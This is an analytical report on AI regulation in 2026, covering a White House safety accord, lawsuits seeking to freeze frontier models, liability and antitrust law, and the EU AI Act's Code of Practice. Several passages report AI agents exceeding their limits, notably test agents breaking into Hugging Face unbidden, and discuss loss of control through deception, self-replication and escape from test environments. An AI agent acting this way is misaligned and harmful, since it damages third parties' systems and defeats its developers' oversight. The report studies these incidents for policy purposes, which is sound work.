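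- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or set testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested. Illinois's audit law at least forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer.

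On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and asked for a legal definition within 60 days. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence use the word for a future system that they think nobody should build yet. If the government uses it for every chatbot, their proposal could sound like a ban on all AI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

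Little had visibly happened under the accord until 3 December, when members of this group met the signatories and set some dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These details come from a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). After nine weeks the accord had produced a timetable, and none of the published dates is for an auditor's report. The dates make failure easier to notice, because from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

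### Promises that companies can take back

Biden had obtained similar pledges in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records a second round that September. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI had signed in one of those rounds. The 2023 signatories promised to let outside experts test their models before release, protect unreleased weights, develop ways to label AI-generated content and study risks such as bias. The accord drops most of these subjects and concentrates on who inside and outside the company checks the controls. That is an improvement in one respect, because a promise to test is more useful when someone is responsible for checking whether the tests work.

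Companies can drop such promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In 2023 it had pledged to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it only requires a developer to publish and justify such a change.

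The pledge failed under the competitive pressure that advocates of regulation had always described. The accord is less exposed to that pressure, since six rivals made the same promise together and an audit is a far smaller burden than a pause. But it also requires much less. A signatory must fix any serious danger its auditor finds, but it has no deadline and doesn't have to stop training in the meantime.

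### Whether security did in weeks what extinction had not done in years

The events of 2026 seem to support the view that campaigners should talk about national security and not mention extinction. The administration went from the announcement of Mythos to an executive order in eight weeks, and from a jailbreak report to a worldwide shutdown in days. More than three years of open letters about extinction had not led to any model being taken off the market.

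But the comparison leaves out Biden's Executive Order 14110, which came within months of the 2023 letters and, unlike the 2026 order, imposed a legal duty. It covered models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Security concerns explain the inclusion of the first two dangers well but the third rather poorly, so warnings about loss of control probably had some influence on the order. The two concerns together had therefore already produced a rule that was stronger on paper than the 2026 order, though it lasted less than 15 months.

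It is also hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of the evidence. Officials could test Mythos, while the 2023 letters described systems that did not exist. A demonstrated danger of any kind might have had the same effect. The accord followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, and its wording about unintended access comes directly from them. Loss of control appeared in a White House document within three months of those incidents, though only as a voluntary promise.

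The security framing clearly helped by supplying the legal power. A president acting without Congress has to use existing statutes, and those that allow fast action concern defence and foreign trade. Even an official motivated by fear of extinction would have had to cite national security in the letter to Anthropic. The framing also limited the remedy. Because export law concerns foreigners, the order targeted foreign users, and it cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. If the company had been able to verify nationality, Americans, including criminals, could have kept using Fable 5.

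### What the measures do about loss of control

The June 2026 order is almost entirely about hacking by people. A model that is excellent at hacking but always obeys its users would probably count as a covered frontier model. A model that hacks no better than its predecessors, but hides its mistakes from its developer and greatly speeds up AI research, would not, although it is closer to what the warnings describe. The benchmark still has some value here, because an AI system trying to escape would need to break into computers, and a model that is bad at hacking is easier to contain.

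Another weakness is that the government sees a model only shortly before partners do, by which time the developer may have been using it internally for months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it is not obvious whom to prosecute when agents break in without being instructed to.

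Export controls reach somewhat further into a company because they can bar foreign staff from accessing a model. Kessler's bureau could have used them against a system that its developer was losing control of, but only by describing the danger as a transfer of technology to foreigners. The accord, the only measure of 2026 without legal force, is also the only one that deals directly with loss of control and covers training.

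A president convinced that a training run might end in catastrophe would have no clear power to stop it. He could learn about the run by signing an order to revive Biden's reporting requirement. He might try to use the Defense Production Act to divert the developer's chips, though nobody has tested the act for that purpose. Restricting foreigners' access to the model's weights fits export law best, according to Rozenshtein. That would hurt any laboratory that depends on foreign researchers, including safety researchers, but a company with enough American staff could continue training.

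## Lawsuits, liability and competition law

A court can order a company to stop an activity even when Congress has not banned it and the president has no clear power to intervene. Four non-profit groups sought such an order when they sued the leading AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. No American statute requires courts to prevent extinction, so the groups rely on older laws about nuisances and unfair business practices. Those laws mostly deal with harm that has already happened. Competition law may even penalise developers for coordinating a slowdown.

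### The suit to freeze frontier AI

*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names as defendants Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund, whose campaign had called the national walkout three weeks earlier.

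EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two court orders the nonprofits want. One would bar the companies from developing or releasing systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, since a new model can be better at programming and worse at biology. If the first order held each company to its own best system, it would preserve the leader's advantage.

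California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, and can win a court order or recover lost money, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing human-level AI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

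A day after the filing, no company had answered in court, and Meta had declined to comment. The defences below are therefore ones the law allows, and the companies may choose others.

### What the plaintiffs have to show

A public nuisance interferes with something the whole community has a right to, such as a usable road or clean water. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and calls it public if it affects a considerable number of people. The groups' accusations follow this wording closely. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

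The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the usefulness of the activity. Extinction would plainly outweigh any product's usefulness, but it has not happened. The break-ins mostly harmed particular organisations, and the companies can point to the hundreds of millions of people who use their products. Other plaintiffs can meet this test more easily. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* describes a nuisance claim by young people whose photographs abusers had already altered with AI.

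The plaintiffs must also connect each company to the harm. The best-documented AI break-ins involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the plaintiffs may need different evidence against Google and SpaceX. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That ruling helps the plaintiffs, who say the AI companies know the danger too. But the paint had already poisoned children, and local governments had brought the case. Other courts have been less willing to extend nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling prescription opioids.

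The companies' best early defence may be that the plaintiffs lack standing, the right to bring the case. A private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from everyone else's. Suing under the Unfair Competition Law may avoid this rule, but that law requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss, provided that a group was countering a threat to its existing mission and did not count the cost of the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view for federal courts the following year, which is a good reason to sue in a state court.

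EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it shifted resources to AI risks. The companies can reply that Irreplaceable launched as a campaign to slow AI down, so this was its normal work. Public Citizen probably has a stronger claim to have diverted resources, because it has campaigned on many other subjects for decades.

Even with standing, the groups need to show that future harm is likely enough to justify an order now. Judges have usually wanted near certainty before stopping a nuisance that does not yet exist, but they may accept a lower probability if the harm would be enormous. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths. In 2011 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning in a case about invasive Asian carp. It accepted that the fish had a non-trivial chance of reaching the Great Lakes and doing vast damage, but refused to order emergency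 barriers, partly because government agencies were already working on the problem. That defence is weaker for AI developers, since no agency has clear power to stop a training run.

The companies have a better argument that the decision belongs to legislators. California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy, and the state has already chosen a policy for frontier AI by adopting SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The groups can answer that SB 53 does not permit anyone to create a nuisance. Still, a full freeze is very unlikely, because a judge would have to halt the main business of several of the world's largest companies on the basis of a disputed forecast, while developers outside the case carried on. An order to isolate test agents better would be much easier to justify, but the groups have asked for more than that.

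The suit could help campaigners even if it doesn't lead to a freeze. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which could reveal more about the incidents than California's reporting law has so far.

### The companies' own warnings as evidence

The groups built their case on what the companies' leaders have said. Their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, wants the companies to "match their rhetoric with action", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on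 harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

Courts normally exclude statements made outside court when someone offers them as proof of what they assert. They make an exception for a party's own statements, including those made by someone authorised to speak for a company. Amodei's estimate can therefore count against Anthropic, but not in the same way against Google. Altman made his 2015 remark before OpenAI existed, so he could not have been speaking for the company. He may not have meant it seriously either. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man who used the remark in an earlier suit in Hawaii conceded that Altman was "probably joking". Courthouse News reports that another group of plaintiffs quoted it when they asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products. Neither suit took ChatGPT off the market.

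Anthropic's recent paperwork for selling shares to the public is probably better evidence than the older quotations. The groups say the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Lawyers check such documents carefully, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them. But companies list even remote dangers to keep investors from complaining later, so the warning is an admission that a catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely.

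The statements are much stronger evidence of what the companies knew than of how big the risk is. Executives' estimates are guesses, and Amodei's 25% covers every way AI's future could go very badly, whoever builds it. He also told CBS News, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the probability of something bad was "very low" if developers built AI in the right way. His company could use that remark to argue for better safeguards instead of a freeze.

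A victory based on such quotations would also give executives a reason to keep quiet. The law would treat a company that had warned the public more harshly than one that had said little, even if both were building the same thing. Meta's leaders, for example, did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and the groups quote only a fairly mild passage by Mark Zuckerberg about "safety concerns" and keeping control of superintelligence.

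### Attorneys general can bring similar cases

State officials do not need to show a special injury, because they sue on the public's behalf. Legal Newsline's *SF, trial lawyers aim at 'Big Food,' seeking huge payday* describes a nuisance suit that San Francisco's city attorney filed in the same court against makers of ultra-processed food. The city attorney or California's attorney general could in principle bring a similar suit against AI developers.

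Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the June complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Uthmeier focused on harm to children and other users, but in September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled when Hindustan Times published *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Uthmeier's request, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. The request may not have caused the pause, because the incidents involving OpenAI's own agents gave the company another strong reason for it.

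Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The states went to court over child safety, but the proposed restriction on self-improvement probably comes from the debate about losing control of AI.

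### Why damages deter extinction poorly

Most lawsuits over accidents seek money after someone is hurt. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. Product liability may also apply if an AI system counts as a product and has a defect or inadequate warnings, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion in Washington. A company harmed by an escaped AI agent might win under either rule. The threat of having to pay damages is supposed to make developers careful beforehand.

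The threat of a lawsuit disappears in the case of extinction, since there would be no victims left to sue and no court to hear them. It is also too weak a deterrent for catastrophes that people survive. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. If a safeguard cost $20 billion and removed the risk, it would be well worth the money for society, but shareholders would lose by paying for it.

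Executives have reasons other than legal liability to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but competition weakens those reasons.

Contracts can weaken the incentive further. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms cannot bind someone outside the contract whose computers an agent attacks, but they may let the provider pass some of the cost to a customer who had much less influence over the agent's behavior.

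### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using smaller accidents to make developers pay for risks that they could never pay for afterwards. When an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, and could easily have caused something far worse, the developer would owe punitive damages as well. In simplified form, the extra payment would be:

punitive damages = expected uncollectable harm ÷ probability of a compensable accident

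If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that a court values at $100 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million. If the same model has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, the punitive damages after that accident would be $100 million divided by 1%, or $10 billion. Having to pay that much would give the developer a reason to take care, even though nobody could ever collect the $100 trillion.

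But somebody has to supply the first probability. At one in 10,000, the same formula gives $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Published estimates of the chance of extinction differ by far more than that. A jury would also have to decide which accidents were near misses, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that would be. Some researchers saw it as a warning of much worse, while California's officials did not consider it serious enough to require a report.

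American law limits such awards too. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. If the victim's losses were $2 million, the developer would normally owe less than $20 million in punitive damages, a tiny fraction of what the formula could require. Large awards for near misses might also discourage companies from reporting them. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have done so if it had expected to owe $10 billion.

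Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before anything went wrong. Keith's panellists discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and jointly cover larger accidents, up to about $16 billion in total. An insurer can inspect a customer and charge more if its safeguards are poor. A shared pool would also give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

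But insurers set prices from past losses, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests the worst losses would exceed what insurers can pay. The nuclear scheme also caps what operators owe, which made investment in nuclear power possible but leaves the public to pay part of the cost of the largest accidents. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, thinks AI's risks are "much larger" than a meltdown at one nuclear power station, according to Common Dreams. If he is right, a similar cap would remove developers' incentive to prevent harm where they need it most. Insurance would probably help more with hacking, which happens often enough for insurers to learn what it costs.

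### Break-ins that nobody intended

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders. Its central offences apply only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Some cover damage caused recklessly, but the access must still be intentional. Victims can also sue, usually once their losses reach $5,000, but they have to prove the same violation.

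An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it. A company normally answers for the intentions of its employees, but no established rule makes it answer for an agent's aims. OpenAI's staff told their agents to hack within a closed test, and the company can argue that nobody there meant them to enter Hugging Face. The case against it would be stronger if staff had realised what was happening and let it continue, so it matters what they understood about the irregularities OpenAI had noticed since May. The panellists in Keith's report warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

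Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would treat two groups differently:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

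Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. The argument would be about whether it had isolated the agents reasonably. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the federal standards agency, NIST, develop standards for using agents securely, according to Crowell & Moring. Courts could then compare a company's precautions with those standards.

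The bill would revive the dispute that SB 1047 caused over open models. If several people modify a published model before it breaks into a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whose precautions failed. Like the June executive order, the bill covers hacking but not deception or recursive self-improvement.

Hawley supports liability without accepting the warning of extinction, and the break-ins are enough to explain this bill. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's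 "morally binding" accord because companies could stop feeling bound.

Other liability bills were prompted by different harms. *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over the harm they cause. Three parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots testified at a hearing where Senator Dick Durbin previewed the bill. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, like the Hawley–Murphy bill, deals with hacking by AI agents. On 7 October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any of these bills could make developers more careful, but none solves the problem that no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

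### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. A company must normally comply with such a demand or challenge it, but the demand is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

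The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company could be guilty of deception if it promised customers that it kept its agents isolated when it did not. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before the injury happens. It can also ask a federal court to stop a company that is about to break the law.

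This makes the FTC Act better suited to a future danger than most liability law, but the agency would still have to prove that the danger was likely and threatened consumers. The evidence for future break-ins is far stronger than the evidence for extinction. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. Trump opposes new restrictions on AI, so an attempt to halt frontier development seems unlikely under his administration. A settlement in which companies promise better isolation and accept outside checks would better fit the agency's usual practice.

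### When rivals agree to slow down

The FTC shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department, and private customers can also sue to enforce it. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court. They claim that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and they want to represent paying customers nationwide.

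The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can slow down at the same time if each decides independently, so the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. They point out that the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay, and that the July staff statement mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This evidence is fairly weak, because public support for an idea is not a commitment, and the leaders' statements did not set a common speed or a date for stopping.

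A real agreement would be much riskier for the companies. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", and the Supreme Court said something very similar in 1978. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. Shared testing standards or warnings about new jailbreaks are easier to defend because companies can still compete. A shared limit on how capable the next model may be looks much more like the engineers' ban.

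An illegal slowdown could lead to large damages that subscribers could collect, whereas nobody would be left to collect damages for extinction. If the slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, their losses would be $240 million, which the law would triple to $720 million.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His argument applies to steps a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but less so to a coordinated pause. Hawley rejected any exemption because he did not want the companies "colluding any further". The government is not publicly known to have issued a waiver since.

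Informal encouragement from politicians would not protect an agreement between developers from federal competition law. In September the sponsors of the three state frontier laws asked developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, with outside verification, as KTVU reports. A state can protect a private agreement only if it clearly adopts the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises it, and the three legislators' letter does neither. The White House Accord gives no immunity either, although its signatories face less legal risk because each promised to check its own systems, not to slow down.

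The Justice Department could tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer would not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers better protection. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, under government supervision, and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A president who wanted to pause AI development could try the same approach without a new law, but would have to argue that building less AI served national defence.

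The subscribers don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). A freeze imposed by the judge in San Francisco wouldn't be a private agreement either. But if the five companies settled that case by jointly promising the same freeze, their customers could challenge the settlement under competition law.

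## The European Union's rules on systemic risk

The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model that poses a systemic risk, a power that no American official clearly has. Developers selling the most capable models in Europe must also address the risk of loss of control. The first draft of the EU's AI Act included neither this power nor this duty. That draft extended product-safety rules to AI, and this origin still limits what the act can do about models that a company uses only internally.

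### A product law meets ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal for the act, published in April 2021, followed the model of EU laws on lifts, toys and medical devices, which require makers to check that a product is safe for its purpose before selling it. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose for which their safety could be checked.

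National governments started discussing this gap in late 2021. The position they adopted in December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to have prompted the idea, but it made the gap much more urgent. CSIS says the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to adapt the act to generative models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list did not mention extinction, although the vote came two weeks after the one-sentence statement on that subject.

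By October, negotiators were close to agreeing on two tiers of rules, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy then objected. In a joint paper in November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. France and Germany each had a promising young developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against the rules.

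Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding duties, and after three days of talks the two sides reached a deal on 8 December that kept both tiers. The three governments got codes of practice as a way for companies to show compliance, but the duties were legally binding and backed by fines. The threshold for the upper tier, 10²⁵ training operations, also suited the three governments. Observers at the time believed that only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had passed it, which left the European developers in the lighter tier.

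### What each side asked for

| Group | Main requests | What the final act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk advocates, chiefly the Future of Life Institute | Binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and independent audits | Binding duties for the largest models, but no compulsory audit, licence or pause |
| Civil-rights and consumer groups | Bans on face recognition in public places, checks on high-risk uses, and rules for general-purpose models | Partial bans with exceptions for the police, rules for high-risk uses, and fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk |
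| Large American developers | Duties on the businesses that put a model to a high-risk use, instead of on its developer | Duties on both |
| European companies | Self-regulation for models and less paperwork | Codes of practice, and fewer duties for open models below the upper tier |

The rules on general-purpose models would probably exist even if nobody had warned of extinction. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms and corporate power, joined other critics of the industry in arguing that the EU must not exempt these models. Copyright holders also wanted to know what data developers had used to train the models.

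The act's preamble describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Concern about copyright or discrimination would not have produced that wording, so warnings of existential risk very probably influenced this part of the text through the summit.

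The outcome fits poorly with Kayser-Bril's theory that talk of catastrophe diverted politicians from present harms. The high-risk rules survived the negotiations, and the companies ended up with extra duties.

### From the threshold to the duties

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open models escape some of the documentation, but the European Commission's *Article 53* makes clear that this exception ends where systemic risk begins. The upper tier works as follows:

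1. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.
2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it, which can be before training ends. It may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument.
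3. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
4. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".
5. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay".
6. It must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

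The quoted duties come from *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The act defines systemic risk by a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the American state laws, it sets no minimum number of victims. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Article 55 does not specify how much testing a company must do or how much risk may remain.

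### The Code of Practice

A code of practice fills in those details. Until a European standard exists, companies may use it to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two of its chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

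That chapter names four risks that signatories must always analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous improvement of AI systems, and covers most of the argument for existential risk.

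Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which ones matter. Civil-rights groups and some members of Parliament objected to this ranking while the code was in draft. The Parliament's 2023 text had put fundamental rights and democracy alongside safety. Compared with that text, the code's priorities are much closer to those of people who warn about extinction.

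Each signatory writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers and states which tiers it considers acceptable. It then tests the model at set points and sends the AI Office a report before release. It must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched and found nobody suitable. The act itself does not require outside evaluation.

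The strongest sentence in the chapter commits signatories to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This amounts to a promise to pause development as well as sale. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a company chooses to accept models that escape their test environment in fewer than 5% of trials, a model that escapes in 4% passes. The AI Office can object that the limit is too generous, but it has no agreed scientific standard to cite.

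The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after most other serious harm. If the code applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. California's officials decided that the attack did not require a report.

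The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Musk's AI business signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

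### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

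The European Commission gave itself detailed procedures in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it finds an apparent breach of the act. On paper, the Commission could therefore move nearly as fast as the US Commerce Department did against Fable 5, with a much stronger legal basis.

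These powers could solve a problem that embarrassed officials earlier in the year. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that they had very little insight into Claude Mythos Preview, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it directly. By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it has not announced an evaluation of any model.

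OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to an official cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In late August the AI Office used its power to request information, sending its first formal requests to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

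The safety questions cover how companies protect their models, which outside parties evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can be fined just for giving a false or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. She suggested that their talk of AI wiping out humanity might partly be marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She thinks today's risks lie mainly in cybersecurity, with biological weapons and terrorism to follow, though the rules she enforces also cover loss of control.

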